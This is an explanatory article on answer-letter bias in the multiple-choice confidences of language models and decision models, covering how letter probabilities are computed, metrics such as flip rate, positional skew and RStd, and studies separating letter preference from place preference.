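# Answer-Letter Bias in Multiple-Choice Confidence: Estimating It, Removing It, and What Remains

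## What a multiple-choice confidence is and why option order changes it

A multiple-choice confidence is the probability that a language model gives to one answer in a list. Researchers use these probabilities when they test models on exam questions, and companies use them when software has to pick one of several fixed actions, such as refunding a customer or sending a replacement. Strictly, the probability belongs to the letter beside the answer, and language models tend to favour some letters over others whatever the answers say. This makes it an imperfect measure of how sure the model is of the answer itself. If an answer moves from A to C, its probability may change even though the question and all the answers are the same. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this tendency selection bias in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*.

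### From scores to letter probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and estimates which token comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the last steps of the calculation. The network produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means the token is more likely. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. To write text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

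A multiple-choice question needs none of the writing. The usual prompt gives the question, then the options, each behind a letter, then the word "Answer:", and stops. The next token ought to be a letter. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, use the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, with two photos attached. What should the agent do next: (A) refund, (B) replace, (C) escalate or (D) ask for more information? The model they started from has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, of which only four matter here. So one keeps the four logits, *z*, and applies the softmax to those alone. For any letter *k*,

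$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C} + e^{z_D}}$$

For instance, if the four letters have logits of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a softmax over them gives letter probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Taking the softmax over the whole vocabulary and then rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one gives the same numbers, because the shared denominator cancels.

Rescaling discards any probability the model put on other tokens and makes the four numbers sum to one, even if every option is wrong. A confidence of 0.64 is therefore conditional on one of the options being correct. Allahyar and colleagues partly address this in knowledge questions by listing "I don't know" as an ordinary option.

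Many readouts also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below one sharpens them. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes fitting the temperature on a separate set of questions so that the probabilities come closer to the actual frequency of correct answers, a property known as calibration. A single temperature cannot remove a preference for one letter, because it scales the preference and the evidence for the answers by the same factor and leaves the most probable letter unchanged.

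Some commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For one of these, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the same prompt and used each letter's share of the answers to approximate its probability.

Since 2026 this way of reading an answer has become a type of product, the decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option in one pass through the network without writing any text. Decision models became prominent after TypeSafe AI announced Jev in September 2026. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, built two from ordinary language models. They restricted the logits of the first answer token to the labels of the valid options, then trained the models to match the answers the models reached after reasoning. Allahyar and colleagues replaced the output layer with a smaller one that has 255 rows, one for each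 possible option code, and copied each row from the original layer's row for the same token. Before any training, their model therefore scored option A exactly as the language model had scored the token "A", including any bias toward that token. They shuffled the options during training to reduce such effects. The rule for breaking ties can also favour a position in the list. In *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026), ties between equal logits go to the option listed first.

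The size of the top probability matters in these systems as well as the choice of answer, because an application can act when that probability is high enough and pass other cases to a person. Duan and colleagues found, with Jev as their main test case, that decision models often identified the most likely outcome correctly but substantially overstated its probability. That error can arise without any preference among letters, so removing letter bias would correct only part of the error in a model's confidence.

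### Letter, place and content

Each option in a multiple-choice prompt has a letter, a place and content. The letter is the identifier in front of the option, which research papers also call the option ID, symbol or label. The place is the option's position in the list, and the content is its text. Confidence in an answer should depend on the content.

In an ordinary prompt the letters appear in alphabetical order, so A always comes first and B second. Reordering the options moves their contents but leaves the letters in place, so A marks the first position in all 24 possible orders of four options. A model biased toward the letter A would give the same answers in every one of those prompts as a model equally biased toward the first position, and reordering could not tell them apart. Zheng and colleagues met this difficulty when they looked for the cause of the bias, and they had to scramble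 or remove the letters to separate the two. The two biases have the same effect on a confidence reading, so the term letter prior covers both. It is the model's preference for each letter regardless of the content beside it, including any preference for the position where that letter normally appears.

A letter prior changes confidence through the softmax. Suppose a question has two options and the letter A adds one point to the logit of whatever content is beside it. If the better content leads by two points on its merits, it leads by three points at A and gets a probability of 0.95, but leads by only one point at B and gets 0.73. Changing the order therefore changes the confidence but not the answer. If the better content leads by only half a point on its merits, it gets 0.82 at A and 0.38 at B, so the answer changes too. A letter prior decides the answer only when the contents have similar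 logits, but it shifts the confidence on every question, though only slightly when the lead is large, so counting changed answers will miss some of the effect on the probabilities.

### One question in four orders

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) gave school science questions to Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model with 3.8 billion parameters. One question was "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", with the options (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar and (D) electrical. The model put its highest probability on A, which is correct. Ok and colleagues then rotated the options three times, each time moving the last one to the top while the letters stayed in place. The model chose A every time.

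| Content at A | Content at B | Content at C | Content at D | Probability on A | Probability on "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | **heat** | light | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | electrical | **heat** | light | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | solar | electrical | **heat** | 0.68 | 0.32 |

These numbers are inconsistent if read as confidences in the options' contents. The model would have to be 56% sure that a radiator gives off electrical energy, 56% sure that it gives off solar energy and 68% sure that it gives off light. These figures add up to 180%, though only one option can be the right answer. The probability of each wrong content also changes with its position. In each row, the probabilities on A and on "heat" add up to 1, within rounding, so the other two contents share at most about 0.01. "Light" therefore gets 0.68 at A and almost nothing at C or D.

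The content of the options still matters. Wrong answers get almost no probability when they are not at A, while "heat" keeps between a third and nearly half. The model's calculation ranks "heat" far above the other options, but the bias toward A hides this. Someone who asked the question only in its original order would have marked the answer correct and not noticed the bias.

Ok and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and it shows what can happen with a small model, not how often it does.

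### The answer-moving test of 2023

Three years earlier, Zheng and colleagues had shown that the effect could change a model's score on a whole exam. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and asked each question without worked examples. For the open models, they took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They moved the correct answer of every question to the same letter, first A, then B and so on, and recorded the accuracy each time. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

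| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The accuracy of llama-30B, a model from Meta, fell from 68.2% to 41.2% on the same questions when the correct answers moved from A to D. A model's preference for certain letters supported its knowledge when the correct answer was at one of those letters and worked against it elsewhere. The preferred letters differed between models, and falcon-inst-40B did best with the correct answers at D and worst with them at A. Moving the answers also changed how models ranked. In the original order, llama-30B trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 14 points, but with every correct answer at A it led by 68.2% to 65.3%.

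The 27-point gap is an extreme case by design, because no ordinary exam puts every correct answer at one letter. When correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, averaging hides much of the effect, but the confidence on each question is still distorted. The models are also old. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues found that two of three recent closed GPT models changed their answers about as often when given the same prompt twice as when the options were reordered.

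### Why the raw number is a poor candidate for a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum uses "degree of belief", "degree of confidence" and "credence" for the same attitude. A person may believe both that Vienna is the capital of Austria and that it has more inhabitants than Budapest, but believe the first more strongly.

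A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, rather than in the sentence itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, most formal models of belief require a rational agent to take the same attitude towards logically equivalent sentences. Reordering the options is a smaller change than replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one, because the sentences stay the same and only their positions change. The proposition that a radiator gives off heat is the same whether "heat" is option A or option D. Even among the three rotated orders, Phi-3-mini's confidence in it was 0.44 in two and 0.32 in the other, so no single number can be called the model's credence.

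Keeling and Street raise a more general problem. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, and these can differ between two wordings of the same question, so choosing one wording as the true measure would be arbitrary. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, agree that a token's probability estimates how likely it is to appear next in a text and is not in itself a strength of belief. But they propose building a credence from these probabilities by asking whether a proposition is true and dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. Probabilities over option letters are rescaled in the same way, but there a preference for one of the letters directly affects the ratio.

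When correct answers are placed at random, the letter carries no information, so it should not affect a model's confidence. If examiners put the right answer at C more often than elsewhere, leaning towards C when unsure would be reasonable, but such a small hint would hardly justify 0.68 for "light". Zheng and colleagues considered whether the letter preferences came from a similar imbalance in the training data, but models of different sizes trained on the same data showed no consistent pattern.

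This counts against treating the raw letter probability as a credence, but the model may still have a credence that letter bias distorts. A kitchen scale with a bowl left on it gives the wrong weight for the flour, but anyone who knows the bowl's weight can subtract it. Letter bias can be removed in the same way only if the model's preference for a letter does not depend on the content beside it.

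This raises the questions of whether the preference can be removed, for example by estimating it and dividing it out of the letter probabilities, and, if so, what remains. Zheng and colleagues, who proposed such a correction, described what is left as the model's "true belief about the option content". That is a much stronger claim than that the corrected numbers no longer depend on option order. Numbers that stay the same under reordering can still shift when someone rewords the question, or be badly calibrated.

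## Measuring how far answers depend on option order

Researchers trying to remove a letter preference need to measure it before and after the correction. The available measures can give conflicting results because option order affects answers in more than one way. Reordering the options may change one model's answers on half the questions without favouring any letter, while changing another's on only a few questions but nearly always to A.

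### Four measures

The simplest measure, which Ok and colleagues call the placement range, is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy in the answer-moving test. For llama-30B, it was 27 points. Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer, computed the accuracy for each group, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies, which they call RStd. For llama-30B, it was 9.7 points. Both measures require knowing the correct answers.

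Averaging a model's accuracy over the four letters also tests whether it uses content. If a model picked letters without regard to content, its accuracies with the correct answer at each letter would add up to 100%, so their mean would be 25% however strongly it favoured one letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applied this test to 400 legal questions with the question itself hidden, to see whether the options alone gave away the answer. Amazon's Nova Pro clearly preferred certain letters, and its mean of 27.1% was not distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no letter preference but gained the most from the options. The strength of a model's letter preference therefore does not show whether it ignores content or whether its score is sound.

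The flip rate is the share of questions for which the content of the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered, so it needs no answer key. Ok and colleagues use the K rotations of a list of K options, which place each option under each letter once. The radiator question counts as a flip because Phi-3-mini chose A all four times, and A held a different option each time. The flip rate does not show which letters the model chose when its answer changed.

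Positional skew measures how unevenly answers are spread across the letters. It is the standard deviation of each letter's share of the answers, computed only on questions whose answers flip when the options are reordered. It is zero if the answers are evenly spread and, with four options, reaches a maximum of 0.433 if they all fall on one letter. This measure doesn't require the correct answers either.

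None of the four measures detects a change in confidence that leaves every choice the same. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, proposed a metric that does. They compute the variance of each content's probability over all possible orders, then average over the contents. In the earlier two-option example, the better content won at both letters, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73, which gives a variance of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.11. For a study of confidence, this metric is closer to the quantity of interest than a count of flips, though it requires access to the probabilities. Guda and colleagues also point out that a model would get a perfect score if it gave every option the same probability in every order.

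### The spread of letter choices as a product

A common summary of letter bias is how unevenly the pooled answers to a benchmark fall across the letters. A set of option orders is balanced if each option's content appears equally often at every letter, as in the cyclic orders. Ok and colleagues showed that, under balanced orders, the unevenness of the pooled answers is exactly the flip rate times the positional skew.

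The proof takes a few lines. Call a question stable if the model chooses the same content in every order. That content visits each letter once, so the model's K answers to the question fall once on each letter, a share of 1/K apiece. Let FL be the flip rate, *g*(*r*) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter *r*, and *f*(*r*) the share of all answers that fall there. Then

$$f(r) = (1-\mathrm{FL})\,\frac{1}{K} + \mathrm{FL}\cdot g(r)$$

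Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = \mathrm{FL}\left(g(r) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The shares in *f* add up to one, and so do those in *g*, so 1/K is the mean of each. Both sides are therefore deviations from a mean. Squaring them, averaging over the letters and taking the square root gives

$$\mathrm{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{std}(g)$$

where std(*g*) is the positional skew.

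Two invented models show what the product can hide. Each answers 100 four-option questions in four cyclic orders, which makes 400 answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 50 | 10 |
| Flipping questions' answers at A, B, C, D | 74, 42, 42, 42 | 34, 2, 2, 2 |
| Stable questions' answers at each letter | 50 | 90 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 124, 92, 92, 92 | 124, 92, 92, 92 |
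| Positional skew | 0.069 | 0.346 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Model X and Model Y have identical pooled counts, but half of Model X's answers depend on the order, with a mild lean towards A, while Model Y is stable on nine questions in ten and picks A almost every time on the rest. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a logic test, had nearly the same spread from opposite combinations of how often answers depended on the order and how strongly those answers favoured one letter.

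If no answer flips, the spread must be zero. But the spread can also be zero when answers flip, because the model can favor different positions on different questions, and these preferences can cancel out. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) had already made the same point about probabilities: a model insensitive to order has no overall preference for a position, but the reverse does not hold.

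RStd and the placement range also depend on the flip rate. A stable question is either right in every order or wrong in every order, so it contributes the same amount to the accuracy at each letter. All the variation between letters comes from the flipping questions. Under cyclic orders, RStd therefore equals the flip rate times the standard deviation across letters of the accuracy on flipping questions, and the placement range equals the flip rate times the range of that accuracy.

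The skew and the accuracy measures can still differ, because only the accuracy measures depend on which option is correct. Suppose a question has the options *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and over the four rotations a model chooses *w*, *x*, *w* and *x*. Its answers fall twice on A and twice on C. If *w* is correct, the model is right when *w* is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, so the placement range for this question is 100 points. If *y* is correct, the model is always wrong and the placement range is zero, though the flip and the skew are unchanged. For this reason, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), which presents each question in eight ways with between four and 32 options, counts changes between the correct answer and a wrong one separately from changes among wrong answers.

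### What goes with each factor

Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew for 41 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They treated each pairing of a model and a benchmark as one case.

The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (−1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite). Part of this is arithmetic. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 20% of them. However, this limit does not restrict the flip rate on four-option tests when accuracy is 75% or less, and there the correlation was still −0.88. It was also −0.94 when Ok and colleagues measured accuracy and the flip rate on different questions. The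 skew was much more weakly correlated with accuracy, at −0.33.

Flips were most common where the model's two leading options were close in probability. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest letter probabilities in the original order. In a typical case, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The figure was 76% among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the gap reflects more than whether the model knows the answer. The earlier two-option example showed the same pattern.

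The skew followed the letter prior. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's prior from 5% of a benchmark's questions and compared it with the letters that attracted the flipping answers on the other 95%. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when the two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The typical cosine on four-option tests was 0.87, and it dropped to −0.10 when they shuffled the prior's letters.

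The flip rate therefore seems to reflect mainly how many questions are close calls for the model, and the skew seems to reflect which letters it favours on those questions. Accordingly, dividing out the letter prior lowers the skew but hardly changes the flip rate. These are correlations, though, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

### Where the measures disagree

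Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, compared flip rate and RStd on four models and 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. They asked each question with its options in every cyclic order, first telling the models to reply with only a letter and then telling them to reason briefly before answering. Both measures below are in percentage points.

| Model | Flip rate, direct | RStd, direct | Flip rate, reasoning first | RStd, reasoning first |
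|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.26 | 2.02 | 13.07 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.54 | 0.42 | 21.25 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.23 | 2.29 | 33.77 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.74 | 5.56 | 53.25 | 0.81 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case. When it reasoned first, its flip rate stayed near 54%, with a change too small to distinguish from chance, while its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81. Dividing RStd by the flip rate gives the unevenness among the flipping questions alone, which fell from about 10 points to about 1.5. The model still changed its answer on more than half the questions, but its accuracy no longer varied much with the letter of the correct answer. Someone who looked only at RStd would conclude that reasoning had almost eliminated the model's dependence on option order.

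A lower flip rate can come with a higher RStd. When Hanna and Feng had Llama-3.1-8B answer in its own words without seeing the options and then match that answer to one of them, its flip rate fell to 49.38% but its RStd rose to 8.81. Claude Haiku 4.5, answering directly, had an RStd below half a point, although more than a fifth of its answers depended on option order.

### Changes that reordering did not cause

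A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Many programs sample tokens at random, and a hosted model may return different text even at temperature zero, where it should always pick the most likely token. Some of the answer changes between two option orders can therefore come from this variation rather than from the order.

Hanna and Feng checked this by sending the same prompts four times at temperature zero, for 100 of the MMLU questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer all four times on 90 questions when it replied directly, but on only 73 when it reasoned first. A flip rate over four cyclic orders also compares four answers, so the figures are roughly comparable, and about half of the 53% flip rate with reasoning could be random variation. This estimate is rough because it uses only 100 questions. Random changes should not favour any letter, which would help to explain why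 RStd fell so far.

For closed models, Ok and colleagues compared two calls with the same order and two calls with different orders on an MMLU subset. GPT-6.1-sol's two answers differed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-5.6-terra the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6-luna showed an increase larger than chance, from 16.8% to 21.0%. Its flip rate over four orders was 34.2%, which would look like a severe order effect without repeated calls in the same order for comparison. Both conditions need the same number of calls, because four answers have more chances to differ than two.

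With the decision model Jev, by contrast, most of the changes in the winner when two options are reversed are effects of order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests to choose between two statements and got the same winner in 98.6% of them. Reversing the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one political science study and 8.5% in another. Jev favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points in the first study but had almost no lean in the other. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, reports a lean towards the first option. The direction seems to depend on the questions, which is a problem for any correction that assumes one fixed preference per model.

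### The size of the effect in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the answer-moving test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters). They used about 14,000 MMLU questions in English and 1,425 translated questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the placement range in percentage points for five of the models. The models answered directly in the first column of figures and were prompted to think step by step in the rest.

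| Model | English, direct | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. On average, the largest models do have much less than the smallest, but the gaps for direct answers do not follow size closely. Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points, against 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in English for six of the eight models. Gaps were often larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was nearly six times its gap in English. Small gaps in these columns may be chance, because the best of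 four accuracies always exceeds the worst by some amount, but gaps of 20 or 30 points are too large to explain that way.

The direct column matters most for confidence, because letter probabilities come from a model that answers without writing reasoning first. With direct answers, even DeepSeek-V4, a frontier-scale model, lost eight points when the correct answers moved from its best letter to its worst. Example questions in the prompt could increase the loss. With five examples and direct answers, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B.

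Li and colleagues also found that thinking models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are almost immune to position bias. They tested this on two DeepSeek models, which is limited evidence about thinking models in general. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across letters with its thinking mode switched on, while DeepSeek-V4's was already so even with step-by-step prompts that thinking could add little. A small placement range also doesn't show how often a thinking model's answer changes with the order, since Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy became nearly even across letters while more than half of its answers kept changing.

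### Benchmarks that are too easy

Accuracy limits the flip rate, so a highly accurate model can have a low flip rate even if it has a strong letter preference whenever it is unsure. A model that is 98% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order, in 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range there were too few errors to reveal a bias, and below it the difficulty of the questions hid the bias. Every frontier model scores above that range on standard MMLU, and Tamba argues that a null result there means "not measurable, not unbiased". The gaps that Li and colleagues found on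 the same benchmark do not really contradict this, because they used far more questions, which makes a small bias easier to detect, and had models answer directly, which leaves more errors to analyse.

A low flip rate on an easy test reveals little, because a model that is almost always right can rarely flip. In *Maya a1* (2026), the language model gemma4-31b answered 106 three-option sentiment questions in every rotation with 99.4% accuracy. Only one question flipped, a rate of 0.9%, but at that accuracy the rate could not have exceeded about 1.8%. On 82 five-option questions, its accuracy of 96.6% allowed a flip rate of up to 17%, and it flipped on 2.4%. The decision model Laya flipped on 31.7% of the same questions. The low rate for gemma4-31b is informative here because its accuracy left room for a higher one.

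### Uneven answer keys and "all of the above"

Counting how often a model picks each letter is not a reliable test for letter bias if the answer key is uneven. If 40% of the correct answers are at C, a perfect model will choose C 40% of the time. Zheng and colleagues did not use the simple count for this reason. Language models also produce uneven answer keys when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that all ten models it examined placed the correct answers significantly unevenly when writing multiple-choice questions. Gemini-3-pro's placement was the most uneven by the study's test.

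Balanced orders solve the problem because every option, correct or not, appears under every letter equally often. A few randomly chosen orders are not enough. When Ok and colleagues drew four random orders instead of using the four rotations, the spread of letter choices typically differed from the product of flip rate and skew by about a sixth, and in the worst case by more than two thirds. The stable answers were no longer distributed evenly across the letters, so part of the spread came from the choice of orders rather than from the model.

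RStd has a related weakness when computed from a benchmark's original option order, as Zheng and colleagues did. Accuracy at A and accuracy at D then come from different questions, and one set may be harder. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, the correct answer to 41 questions was "all of the above" or something similar, and in 37 of these it was at D. They scored GPT-4.1 mini with a method that shows it one option at a time, without letters, so that neither letter nor position could affect the result. Its accuracy was still only 77.4% on questions with the answer at D, against 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Without the "all of the above" questions, the figure for D rose to 82.6%, so most of the apparent bias against D came from differences between the questions.

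Asking every question in all its rotations makes the groups identical and removes this distortion from RStd, but it slightly distorts the flip rate. Rotation sometimes puts "all of the above" at the top of the list, where nothing is above it, and a model that then chooses something else may be reading the option correctly.

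## Separating a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list

Reordering the options leaves the letter A in first place, so it cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the place. The difference matters when changing the prompt, because numbering the options would remove a preference for the letter A but not a preference for first place.

Suppose an option's logit is the sum of three parts, one for its content *c*, one for its letter *l* and one for its place *j*:

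$$z = s_c + a_l + b_j$$

In an ordinary prompt the first option always receives *a*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>, so reordering the contents lets us estimate only the sum. The two terms can cancel. If they are 1 and −1, the model shows no preference in ordinary prompts but shows a position preference when the letters are removed.

Separating the letter and place terms requires prompts in which letters are out of their usual places. The table shows three ways to reverse a list with the contents *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*.

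| Place | Ordinary prompt | Contents reversed | Letters reversed | Whole options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: *w* | A: *z* | D: *w* | D: *z* |
| Second | B: *x* | B: *y* | C: *x* | C: *y* |
| Third | C: *y* | C: *x* | B: *y* | B: *x* |
| Fourth | D: *z* | D: *w* | A: *z* | A: *w* |

Reversing the contents changes both the letter of *w* and its place in the list. Reversing the letters changes only its letter, and reversing whole options changes only its place.

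### Scrambling and removing the letters

Zheng and colleagues ran two tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, using MMLU and the school science questions in ARC. In the first, they scrambled the letters, for example into the order B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared at every place, so a preference for place alone would have affected all the letters equally and brought RStd close to zero. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose, so that only a preference for a place could remain.

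| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters scrambled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Scrambling the letters hardly changed the bias, but removing them almost eliminated it, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were a primary cause. Removing the letters lowered RStd on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across all 20 of their models.

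Some models differed from the average. RStd fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B and from 6.7 to 6.1 for falcon-40B, so both kept a large preference for a place. It rose from 4.1 to 4.9 for llama-2-70B and from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B, although both models improved on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two preferences partly cancelled in these models, as in the example with 1 and −1. They describe the preference for a place as irregular and dependent on the model and the task.

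Removing the letters from the list also makes the model answer with the text of an option instead of a letter, so the fall in RStd could come from either change.

### Reversing letters and places separately

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran all three reversals from the first table on six models and six benchmarks. They measured how often a model's answer to a question differed between the ordinary and reversed prompts. These are the percentages for four of the models on MMLU.

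| Model | Letters reversed | Whole options reversed | Contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 42.6 |

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 reacted more to a change of place than to a change of letter in 17 of 18 comparisons. The larger Llama 2 models reacted more to a change of letter in 9 of 12, mostly by small margins.

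This result for GPT-3.5 seems to be the opposite of the 2023 one, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. RStd measures only preferences that are consistent across questions, while Wei and colleagues counted changed answers, which can also come from inconsistent preferences. GPT-3.5 could have had a consistent preference for certain letters and a stronger but inconsistent sensitivity to place. The studies also used different versions of the model, from June and November 2023. In both of the reversals that isolate one factor, the letters run from D to A, and part of the effect may come from that unusual order. Scrambling the letters lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by three to four points in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

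Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test with 11 models, moving each option together with its letter. RStd rose for some models and fell for others, by widely varying amounts, and the researchers judged the test inconclusive as evidence against a preference for a place in the list.

Recent decision models react to an option's place in the list. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reversed the list while keeping each option's identifier with its content, as in the last column of the first table. A preference for an identifier would favour the same content in both orders, so it could not change the answer. Reversing the list changed the choice of Jev 1.14 on 409 of 1,700 questions (24%), of AutoTrust-JEV-9B, an open model built to behave like Jev, on 42%, and of GPT-6.1-sol on 10%. Some of GPT-6.1-sol's changes may be random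 variation. Random variation explains little of the effect in the open Jev-style models, which gave the same answer to eight identical requests on at least 92% of questions.

### Nonsense questions and uniform labels

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the labels and the form of the answer independently, which the removal test of 2023 had not done. They made 1,000 questions, each with four options, entirely from random words and picked the correct option at random. The content gives no clue to the answer, so a model should score 25%. They put either letters or identical dashes in front of the options, and had 13 open models answer either with a letter or by writing out the option. A small matching model then compared the written answers with the list.

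| | Letters before the options | Dashes before the options |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers with a letter | Every model averages 40% or more, some above 95% | Lower, with some runs near 25%, but Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b stay high |
| Model writes out the option | Six of 13 models average about 25% | Eight of 13 average about 25% |

The form of the answer mattered more than the labels. This seems to suggest that the bias lies in producing a letter, but the design allows another explanation. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and when Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer of the test question to C, they moved the correct answers of the examples to C as well. A model could score well by copying this pattern, which is easy when every example ends in the same letter and much harder when every example ends in different text. In the original order, without the pattern, all the models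 scored about 25%, but a model with its own preference for a letter or position would also score about 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly. Counting the letters that a model picks on nonsense questions, with no examples in the prompt, would be a cleaner test.

Nowak and colleagues did not change the examples on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. There, using dashes and written-out answers made accuracy vary less with the position of the correct answer for nine of the 13 models. This is better evidence about the models' own preferences, though it doesn't separate the effect of the dashes from that of the written answers. On the other benchmarks the variation sometimes increased, and for Llama-3.1-8B it more than tripled on a set of exam questions in four European languages.

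Uniform labels cannot serve a method that reads probabilities from letters, because identical dashes give the model no distinct tokens to choose between.

### Identical options

A more direct probe gives every option the same text, so that only its letter and its place can affect the probabilities. *Maya a1* used this probe on the decision model Laya, assigning letters to places at random. Averaging the probabilities by place shows the preference for a place, and averaging them by letter shows the preference for a letter. The table gives each average's total variation distance from an even split, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the average even. In the parallel layout, an alternative input format, every option has the same position number and the options cannot influence one another inside the network.

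| Number of options | Laya, place | Laya, letter | Parallel layout, place | Parallel layout, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.062 |

With twelve identical options, Laya gave one place in the list a probability of 18% and another only 4%, the highest and lowest of the twelve. After retraining, the parallel layout nearly removed this preference for a place but left much of the preference for certain letters. This is good evidence that the two preferences have separate causes, at least in Laya. Laya scores a marker in front of each option and never produces a letter, so its preference for letters must arise while it reads the list.

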